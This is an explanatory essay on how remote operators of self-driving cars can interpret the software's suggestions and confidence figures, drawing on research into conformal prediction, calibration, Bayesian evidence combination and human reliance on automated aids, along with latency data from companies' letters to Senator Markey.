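Conformal prediction replaces the single figure with a set of options and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A person might ask such a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model lists four possible plans, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a confidence. The software then drops every option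 below a cutoff. The robot carries out the remaining option, or asks the person to choose if several remain.

The cutoff comes from past cases in which people have marked the right option. Ren and colleagues use 400. For a target of 85 per cent, the basic method finds the highest confidence level that the model gave the right option in at least 341 of the 400 cases. If that level is 20 per cent, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of 20 per cent or more. At the lorry, if the model gave 48 per cent to driving round, 30 to waiting, 15 to the detour and 7 to a wider path, the car would ask because two options, driving round and waiting, would remain.

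In symbols, the guarantee is

P(right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error rate that the user accepts. The model's confidence does not have to be calibrated for this to hold. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which strongly favoured the last options on the list whatever these were, the right plan still survived often enough to meet the target. But the robot asked for help in 86 per cent of cases, up from 67. Frequent requests may therefore mean that the scores are poor and not that the situations are hard.

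The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case is like a random draw from the same source as the past ones. The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past cases, or calibration sets, the developers might have collected. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the basic method on predictions of where vehicles would be six seconds later in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. With a target of 90 per cent, the average was 90.1 per cent, but only about 55 per cent of the calibration sets reached the target. KnowNo uses a stricter cutoff so that a given calibration set has a 99 per cent chance of reaching its target.

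KnowNo's guarantee for the whole task also depends on the person answering correctly, so an operator should not rely on it to cover her own mistakes. In the kitchen experiment, the robot asked for help in two-thirds of the trials, so a person who got one answer in ten wrong could lower the success rate by up to about 7 percentage points.

It also doesn't cover whether the robot can carry out its plan. In the same experiment, the plan was right in 87 per cent of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76 per cent. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this gap with a later system, in which a model compares the predicted results of several movements and "none of the above" is an added option. If one movement remains after the comparison, the robot makes it. If several remain, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the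 person to step in and correct the movement. This distinction would also help a remote operator, because choosing between two good paths is a different job from finding one when the car has none.

Ren and colleagues cut requests for help by 10 to 24 per cent compared with simpler methods. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces them further by training the language model to produce smaller sets.

### Unfamiliar conditions

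A system calibrated on one kind of driving may not be calibrated on another. Long and colleagues drew a circle around each vehicle's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position 90 per cent of the time. When they set the circle's size using vehicles driving straight ahead and tested it on vehicles that were turning, it contained the true position only 66.9 per cent of the time. Moving from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference. Their predictor assumed that vehicles keep the same speed and direction, so a better one might handle turns. Still, the result suggests that an operator cannot tell whether a system's calibration will hold by how unfamiliar a situation looks to her.

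Darkness has a similar effect on object detection. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a camera detector's confidence threshold so that it would miss no more than 20 per cent of objects on clear days. With that threshold, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Separate thresholds for night brought the misses back to 20 per cent but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any operator to work with.

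*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), by contrast, found that detectors of the YOLO family, which includes Taylor and colleagues' detector, kept a low calibration error in bad weather, while other designs did less well. The findings are compatible because calibration error covers only the objects that a detector reports, and an object it misses has no confidence figure. An operator who sees ten boxes marked 95 per cent may be right to trust all ten but wrong to conclude that there is nothing else in the street.

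Correcting confidence figures beforehand does not reliably help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied one such correction, temperature scaling, to models that classify satellite images. Under heavy cloud, the calibration error was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it, because the engineers had chosen the temperature on clear images. In driving, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that standard corrections barely changed the calibration of systems that locate objects in three dimensions when the sensor data was degraded. A correction that accounted for how unusual the input was did better.

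Whether the calibration data includes each condition matters more than how often each one appears. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a warning system that was meant to miss 5 per cent of failures. When one type of failure became more common, the miss rate stayed near 5 per cent as long as the calibration data included some examples of it, but rose sharply if there were none. A company that calibrates its cars with data from a few snowy days is therefore much better placed than one with no snow data, even if snow is rarer in its data than on its roads.

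The car can also create new conditions by acting. When it pulls out round the lorry, an oncoming driver may brake, flash her lights or speed up to get through first. Predictions based on traffic that was not reacting to the car may then no longer hold. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) handles this by repeatedly recalibrating as the other vehicles respond.

### The cases that reach an operator

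Even a system that is well calibrated overall can mislead its operators, because they see only some of its decisions. Suppose it gives 1,000 decisions a confidence of 70 per cent, and 700 of them are right. It handles 800 itself and sends the other 200 to operators because the scene is novel.

| Who decides | Marked 70% | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car alone | 800 | 600 | 75% |
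| An operator | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All decisions | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

The company can truthfully report that suggestions marked 70 per cent confident are correct 70 per cent of the time overall, even though only 50 per cent of those the operator receives are correct. If the break-even point, above which following a suggestion is better than rejecting it, lies between 50 and 70 per cent, she will follow suggestions that she should reject.

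Requests distort the figure in this way only when they depend on information that the figure leaves out, such as the novelty of the scene. If the car asks whenever its confidence is below 75 per cent, and for no other reason, the operator receives every decision marked 70 per cent, and 70 per cent of them are right. Chow's rule, under which a system declines to answer below a fixed confidence, also avoids the distortion. Some robots, however, do use information that the figure leaves out. The system in *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) scores how unlike its training data a task is, and uses the scores to decide whether the robot should act, think for longer or stop.

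Conformal guarantees have the same weakness. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug discovery dataset in which the sets were supposed to miss the true result 1 per cent of the time. For the compounds marked as active, which a chemist would pursue, more than 30 per cent of the sets were wrong. Similarly, a robot like KnowNo could have an overall success rate of 85 per cent, made up of 95 per cent in the two-thirds of cases where it asks for help and 65 per cent where it acts alone. The operator would see the cases where the robot is more reliable, and nobody would hear about the others until something went wrong.

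Another distortion arises before the request is sent, when the planner picks one suggestion from many candidates. Some candidates score too high by chance, and a planner that takes the highest score tends to pick those. Even if its estimates are right on average for every candidate, its estimate for the one it chooses will on average be too high. Economists and statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and *SAFER* (2026) applies it to driving.

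Zhuang and colleagues measured how choosing among many answers affects the reliability of a model's confidence scores. Of the single answers that the model scored at 80 to 90 per cent, 92 per cent were right. When the model picked the best of 32 answers and scored it in the same range, only 78 per cent were right. In driving, *DriveTTO* (2026) enlarged the pool of candidate paths for six planners. The best path in the pool improved, but the paths that a single scorer picked got worse. A message that the car has "considered 500 paths" should not reassure an operator unless the company has checked that the confidence figures are reliable for the paths the car selects.

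The remedy in both cases is to calibrate confidence on the decisions that people actually receive. Zhuang and colleagues did this for several ways of selecting answers, after which confidence differed from accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, though by up to 6.1 on unfamiliar data. A company could do the same with its log of requests, and show 50 per cent when the software's confidence is 70 per cent and the scene is novel. If that 50 per cent were based on 200 past requests, it would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. The log also can't show whether a path was safe if the operator rejected it and the car took the detour.

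### What another look can settle

Two suggestions marked 60 per cent can call for different responses. If the uncertainty arises because a lorry blocks the car's view of the oncoming lane, a camera further up the street would resolve it. If the car has a clear view of a cyclist but cannot predict whether she will turn left, another camera would not help, although waiting a few seconds might.

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more information could remove it and aleatoric if it comes from chance in the world. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a simple example to prove that collecting more training data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, contrary to the textbook definition. All the training data come from one place, where every outcome is a coin flip. In a second place, a hidden switch fixes the outcome. However much data a system collected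 from the first place, it could still give the outcome in the second a 50 per cent chance, though a single observation there would reveal the answer. Similarly, one image from beyond the lorry would be enough to show the van on the other side, which a million more images from behind the lorry would not reveal.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource. An operator's resources are another camera, the recorded footage, a short wait or a call to somebody on the street. A confidence figure of 60 per cent, on its own, does not show her which of these could change it.

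Some systems could offer a separate figure for epistemic uncertainty, usually based on how much the models in an ensemble disagree. Young shows that this disagreement can fall to zero while the real uncertainty remains, because models trained in the same way on the same data can converge on the same answer. An operator who takes low disagreement to mean there is nothing more to find out may skip a check that would have shown her the van.

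### A number, a band, a ranked list or a set

The form of the display also determines what an operator can do with it.

| Form | At the lorry | What she can decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | The path is 87% likely to be safe | Whether to follow, given a threshold | Which other action to take |
| Band | The chance is between 80% and 94% | Whether the threshold is clearly met or missed | What to do if the threshold is inside the band |
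| Ranked list | Drive round 60%, wait 20%, detour 20% | Which alternatives to examine | Whether the top option is safe enough |
| Set | Drive round or wait | Which actions to drop | Which remaining action is best |

A single confidence figure suits a request to approve or reject one plan, as long as the figure describes that plan and matches the results of past requests. A range also shows how uncertain the figure is. If the threshold for approval is 97.7 per cent, a range of 80 to 94 per cent leads to the same decision as a single figure of 87, because the whole range is below the threshold. If the threshold is 88 per cent, it falls inside the range, so the decision is close and the plan may be worth another look.

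A band can also be an area on the map. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) produces areas that should contain a vehicle at each future moment, and an operator could check whether the car's path avoids them. These areas grow quickly. With Long and colleagues' simple predictor, the radius grew from about 1 metre after half a second to 27 metres after six seconds, which would cover the whole width of the street and much of its length. The areas' accuracy also needs checking. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) note in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* that the confidence levels of such predictors often go unexamined, and they found that a robot planned better after they corrected those levels.

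A ranked list is more useful when the operator has to choose among several actions. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) argues that keeping several possibilities in view lets a robot delay its commitment or ask a question. An operator should respond differently to confidences of 60, 20 and 20 percent than to 40, 38 and 22 percent, even if the same action comes first in both lists. But the order reflects the planner's scores, which may leave out consequences that only the operator can see, such as blocking an ambulance behind the car.

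A set is the most modest of the four. It doesn't rank the remaining actions, and a set that contains every action shows the operator only that the software cannot help. It may be the best choice where a company doesn't trust its percentages, because the conformal guarantee holds even for badly calibrated scores. But the guarantee requires past cases like the present one, so it can't be relied on during the first night of snow if the company has calibrated only on dry roads.

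## What the operator needs to see, and how to combine it with the suggestion

An operator who sees the same images as the software and interprets them the same way can only delay the car. She improves the decision if she has information the software lacks, for instance that the shop beside the lorry takes deliveries at this hour. She also improves it if she judges the scene better, for example by recognising that the obstacle the software has detected is an empty bag.

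*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* defines the marginal value of an AI system's signal as the value of the person's and the system's information used together, minus the value of the person's information alone. Similarly, the value the operator adds is the combined value minus the value of the system's information alone. The operator adds nothing if the system's estimate already includes everything she can see and she interprets it no better than the system does.

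### Combining evidence with odds

Bayes' rule gives the right way to add new evidence to an existing estimate, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a statement are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a chance of 60 per cent means odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false.

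Suppose the software is 60 per cent sure that the lorry is parked, rather than paused and about to leave. The operator sees a man unloading boxes. If she would see this at 40 per cent of parked lorries but only 5 per cent of those about to leave, the likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 5, or 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 raises them from 1.5 to 12, so the chance that the lorry is parked rises to 12 ÷ 13, or 92 per cent. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 lorries, 600 are parked and 240 of those show unloading, while 400 are about to leave and 20 of those show it, so 240 of the 260 lorries that show unloading are parked.

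Evidence can also lower the odds. If the driver is six times as likely to climb into the cab when the lorry is about to leave as when it is not, seeing the driver climb in lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.25, which is a 20 per cent chance.

The rise to 92 per cent is correct only if the software has not already taken the unloading into account. Suppose its cameras have picked out the man and the open doors, and its 60 per cent reflects them. The operator may still notice something it missed, such as a tall stack of boxes waiting on the tail lift. If this detail is only 1.5 times as likely when the lorry is parked as when it is not, the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.25 and the chance from 60 to 69 per cent.

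The two calculations are consistent. The whole scene of unloading multiplies the odds by 8, and the software has already applied a factor of about 5.3, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for the operator. If she multiplies by 8 again, she counts most of the evidence twice. When the rest of the path is plainly clear and she cannot wait, this mistake changes her choice, because it gives her a confidence of 92 per cent instead of 69, and the break-even confidence is 88.

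The operator won't know these ratios exactly, but she can ask how often she would see the same cue if the software were wrong, and whether the software has probably already taken it into account. A cue that is equally likely whether the software is right or wrong should not change her confidence in the suggestion, however vivid it is.

Two sources of evidence that are each too weak to act on can be strong enough together. Suppose a lorry is equally likely to be parked or about to leave. The software's evidence raises the chance of one of these to 60 per cent, and the operator's separate evidence alone would raise it to 86 per cent. Neither reaches the 88 per cent needed to act, but odds of 1.5 to 1 and 6 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, which is a chance of 90 per cent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a similar medical case, in which a disease is so rare that neither the doctor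 nor the AI system alone can become confident enough to treat it.

### Shared cameras and shared mistakes

A remote operator usually sees the street through the car's own cameras. Low sun that hides a cyclist from the software may also hide the cyclist from her, and a lorry that blocks the cameras blocks her view too. Her agreement with the suggested action is then weaker confirmation than it seems.

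Suppose the software and the operator each miss 100 of every 1,000 hazards. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same hazard 10 times in 1,000. If the operator misses half of the hazards that the software misses, because the same glare affects both, that number rises to 50. The operator then catches 50 of the software's 100 misses instead of 90, even though each is as accurate as before.

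*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models what happens when people treat such overlapping information as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. When the overlap is small, people still benefit from the AI system's advice. When it is moderate, only advice from a strong system helps, and advice from a weak one makes their decisions worse. When it is large, either the person alone or the system alone does better than a person with advice. These results come from a mathematical model, and nobody has published the overlap for a robotaxi and its operator. The overlap is probably large when both depend on the same cameras, and smaller when the operator can replay the scene, hear the street or call someone there.

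### Experiments with coloured dots

Even without any overlap, people combine evidence poorly. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) showed participants images of random blue and orange dots, split 52 to 48 per cent, and asked which colour was more common. Each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with a simulated aid, after practice with both. Participants knew that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time. Its errors were independent of theirs. Before each image, the aid's verdict appeared for one second.

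The three experiments had 40, 37 and 36 participants. In the first and third, the aid gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. The third also awarded points for right answers and deducted them for wrong ones.

Bartlett and McCarley measured how well people told the two colours apart with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

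d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of orange images that a person called orange, the false alarm rate is the share of blue images that she called orange, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a d′ of 5 is nearly perfect. The aid's was 3. If two judges make independent errors, the best possible combination of their evidence has

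d′(both) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

Over the three experiments, the aid raised people's d′ by 0.54 on average, which left them 1.00 short of this ideal. That means they were right about 84 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the aid. Copying the aid every time would have given 93 per cent, and an ideal combination about 97.

The participants leaned towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. The data don't show whether they demanded somewhat less evidence for the colour that the aid named or gave way in a fixed share of disagreements, with a different share for each person. Bartlett and McCarley think the first explanation is more plausible. It would also be less worrying for an operator, because people would then overrule the aid mostly when they had strong evidence of their own.

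Showing the strength numbers made no detectable difference. The aid improved d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments that showed them and by 0.55 in the one that did not. This suggests that a confidence figure may not improve decisions by itself, but the test was a hard one because participants learned only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. "2.14" was therefore less informative than "98 per cent" would have been. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley later varied the format of the aid's cues and found no effect on how much people depended on it.

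Other experiments varied the aid's quality. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley used aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 per cent of the time, and the two better ones improved people's discrimination. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis from the same university, explains the title's irony. People came closer to the ideal as the aid got worse, but only because the ideal use of a useless aid is to ignore it. *Leaving money on the table*, with 127 participants, found that people fell furthest short of the ideal with the most reliable aid and also with the hardest task. The finding about task difficulty is more relevant to an operator because she gets the car's hard cases.

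Dots are very different from a street scene, but *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found similarly inefficient use of an aid when people judged whether two faces belonged to the same person.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from professionals. The researchers hired 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and state the probability of each possible finding. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI system's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The AI system was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but never used clinical histories, so only the radiologists had that information.

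Most of the radiologists read different cases in each condition. Another 33 read every case in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI system's answers. The last 35 read each case without the AI system and then with it. Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists, because most of these findings have no definitive test.

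The AI system was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Its AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two groups, was 0.85, and a statistically ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own readings would have reached 0.88. Seeing the predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the system's by 18 per cent, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their error, by 4 per cent.

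The average conceals gains and losses that cancel out. The radiologists did better with the AI system when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from own reading)

A person who combined the evidence correctly would set both weights to 1 and use a likelihood ratio that allowed for the overlap between her reading and the AI system's. In the best-fitting version, b, the weight on the AI system's prediction, was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and the radiologists behaved as though there was no overlap. With b at 0.26, a prediction that should multiply the odds by 8 multiplies them by only about 1.7.

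These two mistakes can partly offset each other, because counting evidence twice does less damage when the evidence gets little weight. But giving evidence too little weight cannot correct a move in the wrong direction. For example, an AI system might give a 30 per cent chance to a finding that is present in 10 per cent of patients. Taken alone, that prediction is evidence for the finding. But a radiologist who has seen strong signs of the finding on the same X-ray might have expected the AI system to give 70 per cent, and should then become less sure. In the experiment, predictions between 20 and 60 per cent raised the radiologists' probabilities on average, when correct reasoning would have lowered them.

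The researchers estimate that the radiologists' way of reasoning pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of cases, and in those cases the AI system made them less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to the AI system alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. The equivalent for a car would be to show the operator the scene without the suggestion. This is worth testing where operators are called in because the car is unsure, since the radiologists did worse with the AI system's prediction when it was unsure. But the comparison is limited, because the radiologists had no feedback from which to learn the AI system's tendencies, and a suggested path shows the operator what the car can physically do, which a probability of fluid on the lung does not.

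Two later papers used the same data. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, studied 140 of the radiologists on 15 diagnostic tasks and found that experience did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI assistance. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, measured how often the yes-or-no judgements of all 227 radiologists agreed with the specialists'. On this measure, accuracy rose slightly with the AI system, from 90.09 to 90.61 per cent.

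Martin also compared each radiologist's average confidence with her actual accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between the two gained more from the AI system, by about half a percentage point for a typical difference in the gap. Less accurate radiologists gained more than others with a similar gap, by about 0.7 of a point for a typical difference in accuracy. The result for the confidence gap is fairly fragile, since it lost statistical significance in several of Martin's own checks, including one with a different measure of calibration. Still, it makes sense that a person needs to know how good she is before she can decide when to defer to the system. Companies could help at little cost. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it already scores its agents on correctness, so it could show each agent her record for each type of request.

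### What the screen should show

In the lorry case, the operator needs eight kinds of information, some to judge the street for herself and some to know what the software has already taken into account.

| Information | What the operator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Live view | Whether anyone is in the path now |
| Replayed view | How long the lorry has stood there, and where its driver went |
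| What the system has detected | Whether the software has noticed the man with the boxes |
| Intended path | Where the car will cross the centre line and where it will return |
| Available alternatives | Whether the side street is open and the car can reverse |
| Traffic outside the frame | What is coming from beyond the lorry, and what is waiting behind the car |
| Local rules | Whether the car may cross this line to pass an obstruction |
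| Age of the picture | Whether a van could have arrived since the camera recorded it |

The system's detections help her decide how much weight to give her own observations. If the screen draws a box round the man at the tail lift, she should assume that the 60 per cent already reflects him and change it only a little. If there is no box, he is probably new evidence, and she should make the larger change. This is only a rule of thumb, because software can detect an object without using it in its estimate. A missing box may also be a reason to distrust the suggested path, because the software may have planned it as if nobody were standing there.

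The screen should show the alternatives alongside the intended path, since approving a path means preferring it to something else. If it shows only the suggested path round the lorry, the operator has to remember that the car could also wait or turn back. She may know about a side street but not that a delivery van has just blocked it.

Information about traffic outside the cameras' view is the hardest to supply. The tools the seven companies described to Markey show the surroundings from the vehicle's own position, and the lorry blocks the part of the road the operator most needs to see. A passenger may have a better angle. Tesla's operators can talk with riders who ask for help, while Motional's have no access to cabin cameras or sound. The operator should give a passenger's report extra weight because it doesn't come through the car's sensors, although a passenger in a hurry may be too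 ready to say the road is clear.

Displaying the road rule that applies to a manoeuvre would help operators who work in a different country or state from the car. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence, and Waymo says it trains them on the road rules of the places they serve. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this inadequate and argues that operators should generally hold a US licence. A US licence shows that somebody has passed a test on American roads, but rules also differ between American states and cities, so an agent in Michigan who helps a car in California may not know some of the local rules. Zoox gives its operators extra training when its service area grows, which suggests that it does not rely on a licence alone.

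### Building a picture of the street

The operator also has to understand what is on the screen. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, the standard one, divides it into perceiving the things around you, grasping what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. At the lorry, the operator might perceive a van in the distance, grasp that it is moving towards the car in the lane the car needs to use, and project that it will arrive before the car has finished passing. An operator who only perceives the van could still approve a bad path.

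Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how fast this understanding develops in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

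Drivers who take over from an automated system usually act well before that. Bo Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a take-over request. A driver can therefore take the wheel with only a rough idea of how fast the car behind is approaching.

A remote operator has less to start from than that driver. A moment ago she may have been looking at a street in another city, and she cannot feel the car move or turn her head to look past the lorry. The car is usually standing still, though, which helps. How much awareness she needs also depends on the request. To say which lane a row of cones closes, she needs to know the layout of the scene but not how fast anything is moving. To approve a path into the oncoming lane, she needs to know both, and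 speed takes longer to judge.

Replay can show the operator what happened earlier, but it takes time. If she watches the last 20 seconds at normal speed, the live scene will have moved on 20 seconds by the time she finishes. She should therefore look at the live view just before she answers.

Companies' performance measures could work against this. Waymo scores handling time as well as correctness, and Motional tracks how long its operators take to connect and resolve a request. Quick answers matter to the people stuck behind the car, but an operator under pressure to respond in five seconds will often do so before she can judge how fast an approaching van is moving.

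### Transmission delay and answering time

Latency is the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator. Markey asked the companies for their average and worst-case latency, and his office later published the figures they gave in their letters and follow-up correspondence.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
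| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | none published |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | none published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | none published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms to the car | none published |
| Zoox | none published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | none published | none published |

Waymo argues that latency depends much less on physical distance than on the route through the network, and notes that its two American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that latency is two-thirds higher for the centres abroad than for the American ones. Both statements are accurate, and the disputed difference is a tenth of a second.

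How much a short delay matters depends on the job. The office cites research by Neumeier and colleagues (2019) as suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, because a remote driver has to correct the steering continuously. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

For remote assistance, the time the operator takes to think is usually far longer than the transmission. Waymo's letter puts the average time from a request to its answer at "a matter of seconds", including transmission in both directions and the agent's review. It doesn't give an exact figure or separate easy requests from hard ones. When an answer reaches the car, the age of the picture behind it is

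latency to the operator + time since she last looked + latency to the car

Suppose the operator looks at the oncoming lane and answers 8 seconds later. With Waymo's median latencies, her information is 8.3 seconds old when her answer reaches the car if she works in the United States, and 8.5 seconds old if she works abroad. A van at 50 km/h travels about 115 metres in 8.3 seconds and 118 metres in 8.5. If she checks the lane again 2 seconds before she answers, the van travels only about 32 to 35 metres between that check and the answer's arrival. The second check cuts the distance by about 83 metres, while working in the United States rather than abroad cuts it by about 3 metres.

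The picture also has to stay accurate until the manoeuvre ends. At 10 km/h, the car needs about 11 seconds to cover the thirty metres on the wrong side of the road. Together with the 8.5 seconds, that is long enough for a van to come from about 270 metres away and meet the car before it returns to its lane. No operator can see that far on a narrow street with a lorry in the way. She can confirm that the lorry is parked, the gap is wide enough and the lane was empty when she looked, but the car has to keep checking for a van.

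An outdated image is more dangerous when the scene can change without any vehicle approaching. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an operator. The office asked whether a slow connection had left the operator with an old image, or whether the operator lacked a US licence, but had no answer to either question. A clock on the screen showing the age of each image would at least let operators rule out an old image before replying.

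## How people respond to suggestions and stated confidence

Even with an up-to-date picture of the street and a calibrated confidence, an operator can misuse a suggestion in two opposite ways. Overreliance is following a suggestion when the available information favours another choice, and underreliance is rejecting one when the information favours following it. In the lorry example, the operator overrelies on the system if she approves the path at 60 per cent confidence without looking at the oncoming lane. She underrelies on it if she orders the detour when the confidence is 99 per cent and the road is visibly empty to the far end of the manoeuvre.

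Both definitions depend on what the operator could know at the time. Many experiments use a simpler rule, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes as the traditional view. Accepting a wrong recommendation counts as overreliance, and rejecting a right one counts as underreliance. The rule is easy to apply, but it judges decisions by their outcomes, which depend partly on luck. If 100 operators each approve a path that is 99 per cent likely to be safe, on average one of those paths will turn out to be unsafe. The operator who approved it counts as overreliant, although she made the same decision as the other 99. If 100 operators each blindly approve a path that is only 60 per cent likely to be safe, on average 60 of them will not count as overreliant.

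Some researchers compare a person's answers before and after the advice, but they label the results differently. If a person starts with a wrong answer and then adopts correct advice, one scheme calls this "correct AI reliance". Another calls it "beneficial over-reliance" because it focuses on how far the machine's answer dominates the person's own. Overreliance rates from two papers may therefore not measure the same thing.

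### How often people follow, and in which cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a measure based on expected results. It requires the person's own answer from before she sees the suggestion. Her reliance level is then

P(she follows the suggestion | the suggestion differs from her first answer)

When an operator's own answer matches the system's suggestion, nobody can tell which one she followed, so these cases don't count in measuring reliance. Guo and colleagues compare her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks whichever of the two answers has the better expected payoff. She overrelies on the system if she follows it more often than this ideal does, and underrelies if she follows it less often.

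An operator can follow the right number of suggestions but choose the wrong ones to follow. Guo and colleagues therefore divide her shortfall into two parts:

- reliance loss = (R − Rm) ÷ Δ
- discrimination loss = (Rm − B) ÷ Δ

R is the ideal decision-maker's average payoff and B is the operator's. Rm is the best payoff possible when following the same number of suggestions as the operator. Δ is R minus the payoff from always following the suggestion or always keeping the first answer, whichever is higher.

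Suppose an operator disagrees with the car's suggestion in 100 requests, and exactly one of them is right each time. Fifty of the scenes are clear, and the suggestion is right in 90 per cent of them. The other 50 have low sun, and the suggestion is right in only 30 per cent of those. Always following the suggestion gives 60 right decisions, and never following it gives 40. Ideally, the operator follows it only in the clear scenes, which gives 80 right decisions, so Δ is 20.

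| Operator | Follows in clear scenes | Follows in low sun | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50 | 0 | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| Follows too often | 50 | 20 | 72 | 40% | 0% |
| Follows the wrong cases | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0% | 150% |

The operator in the last row follows suggestions exactly as often as the ideal one but does worse than if she had approved everything. She needs to learn that low sun makes the system's suggestions unreliable. Telling her to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not help.

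Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments and found this second kind of loss where the original researchers had suspected the first. In one experiment, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI system. The original researchers thought that participants had followed it too readily. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from choosing the wrong answers to accept. In another experiment, people judged whether defendants would be arrested again. They did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no, and no fixed rule linked their probabilities to their yes or no answers. An operator may similarly judge the risk well and then make a choice that doesn't fit it, which is a reason to give her a threshold beforehand.

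The measure has its own weakness when every case is unique, as written questions and street scenes are. The data then contain only one outcome for each case, so Guo and colleagues' main calculation gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, which exaggerates what a person could have achieved. Their conclusions held in a second calculation that groups similar cases. A company could apply the method by asking operators to record their own answers to a sample of requests before the suggestions appear.

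### Drivers with enough time

Zhang and colleagues, whose ratings supplied the break-even points for the blind junction, used a related measure to test drivers' choices. In their second study, 54 people used a driving simulator on a desktop monitor. A voice stated that the car's accuracy was 60, 90 or 99 per cent, and the car drove itself for 15 to 60 seconds. The voice then described a task and suggested what to do. The driver had to decide whether to avoid a possible collision at a junction, whether to overtake a slow vehicle, or whether to take a long or short route. The picture froze until the driver pressed one of two keys. Each person made 36 choices and never learned the outcomes.

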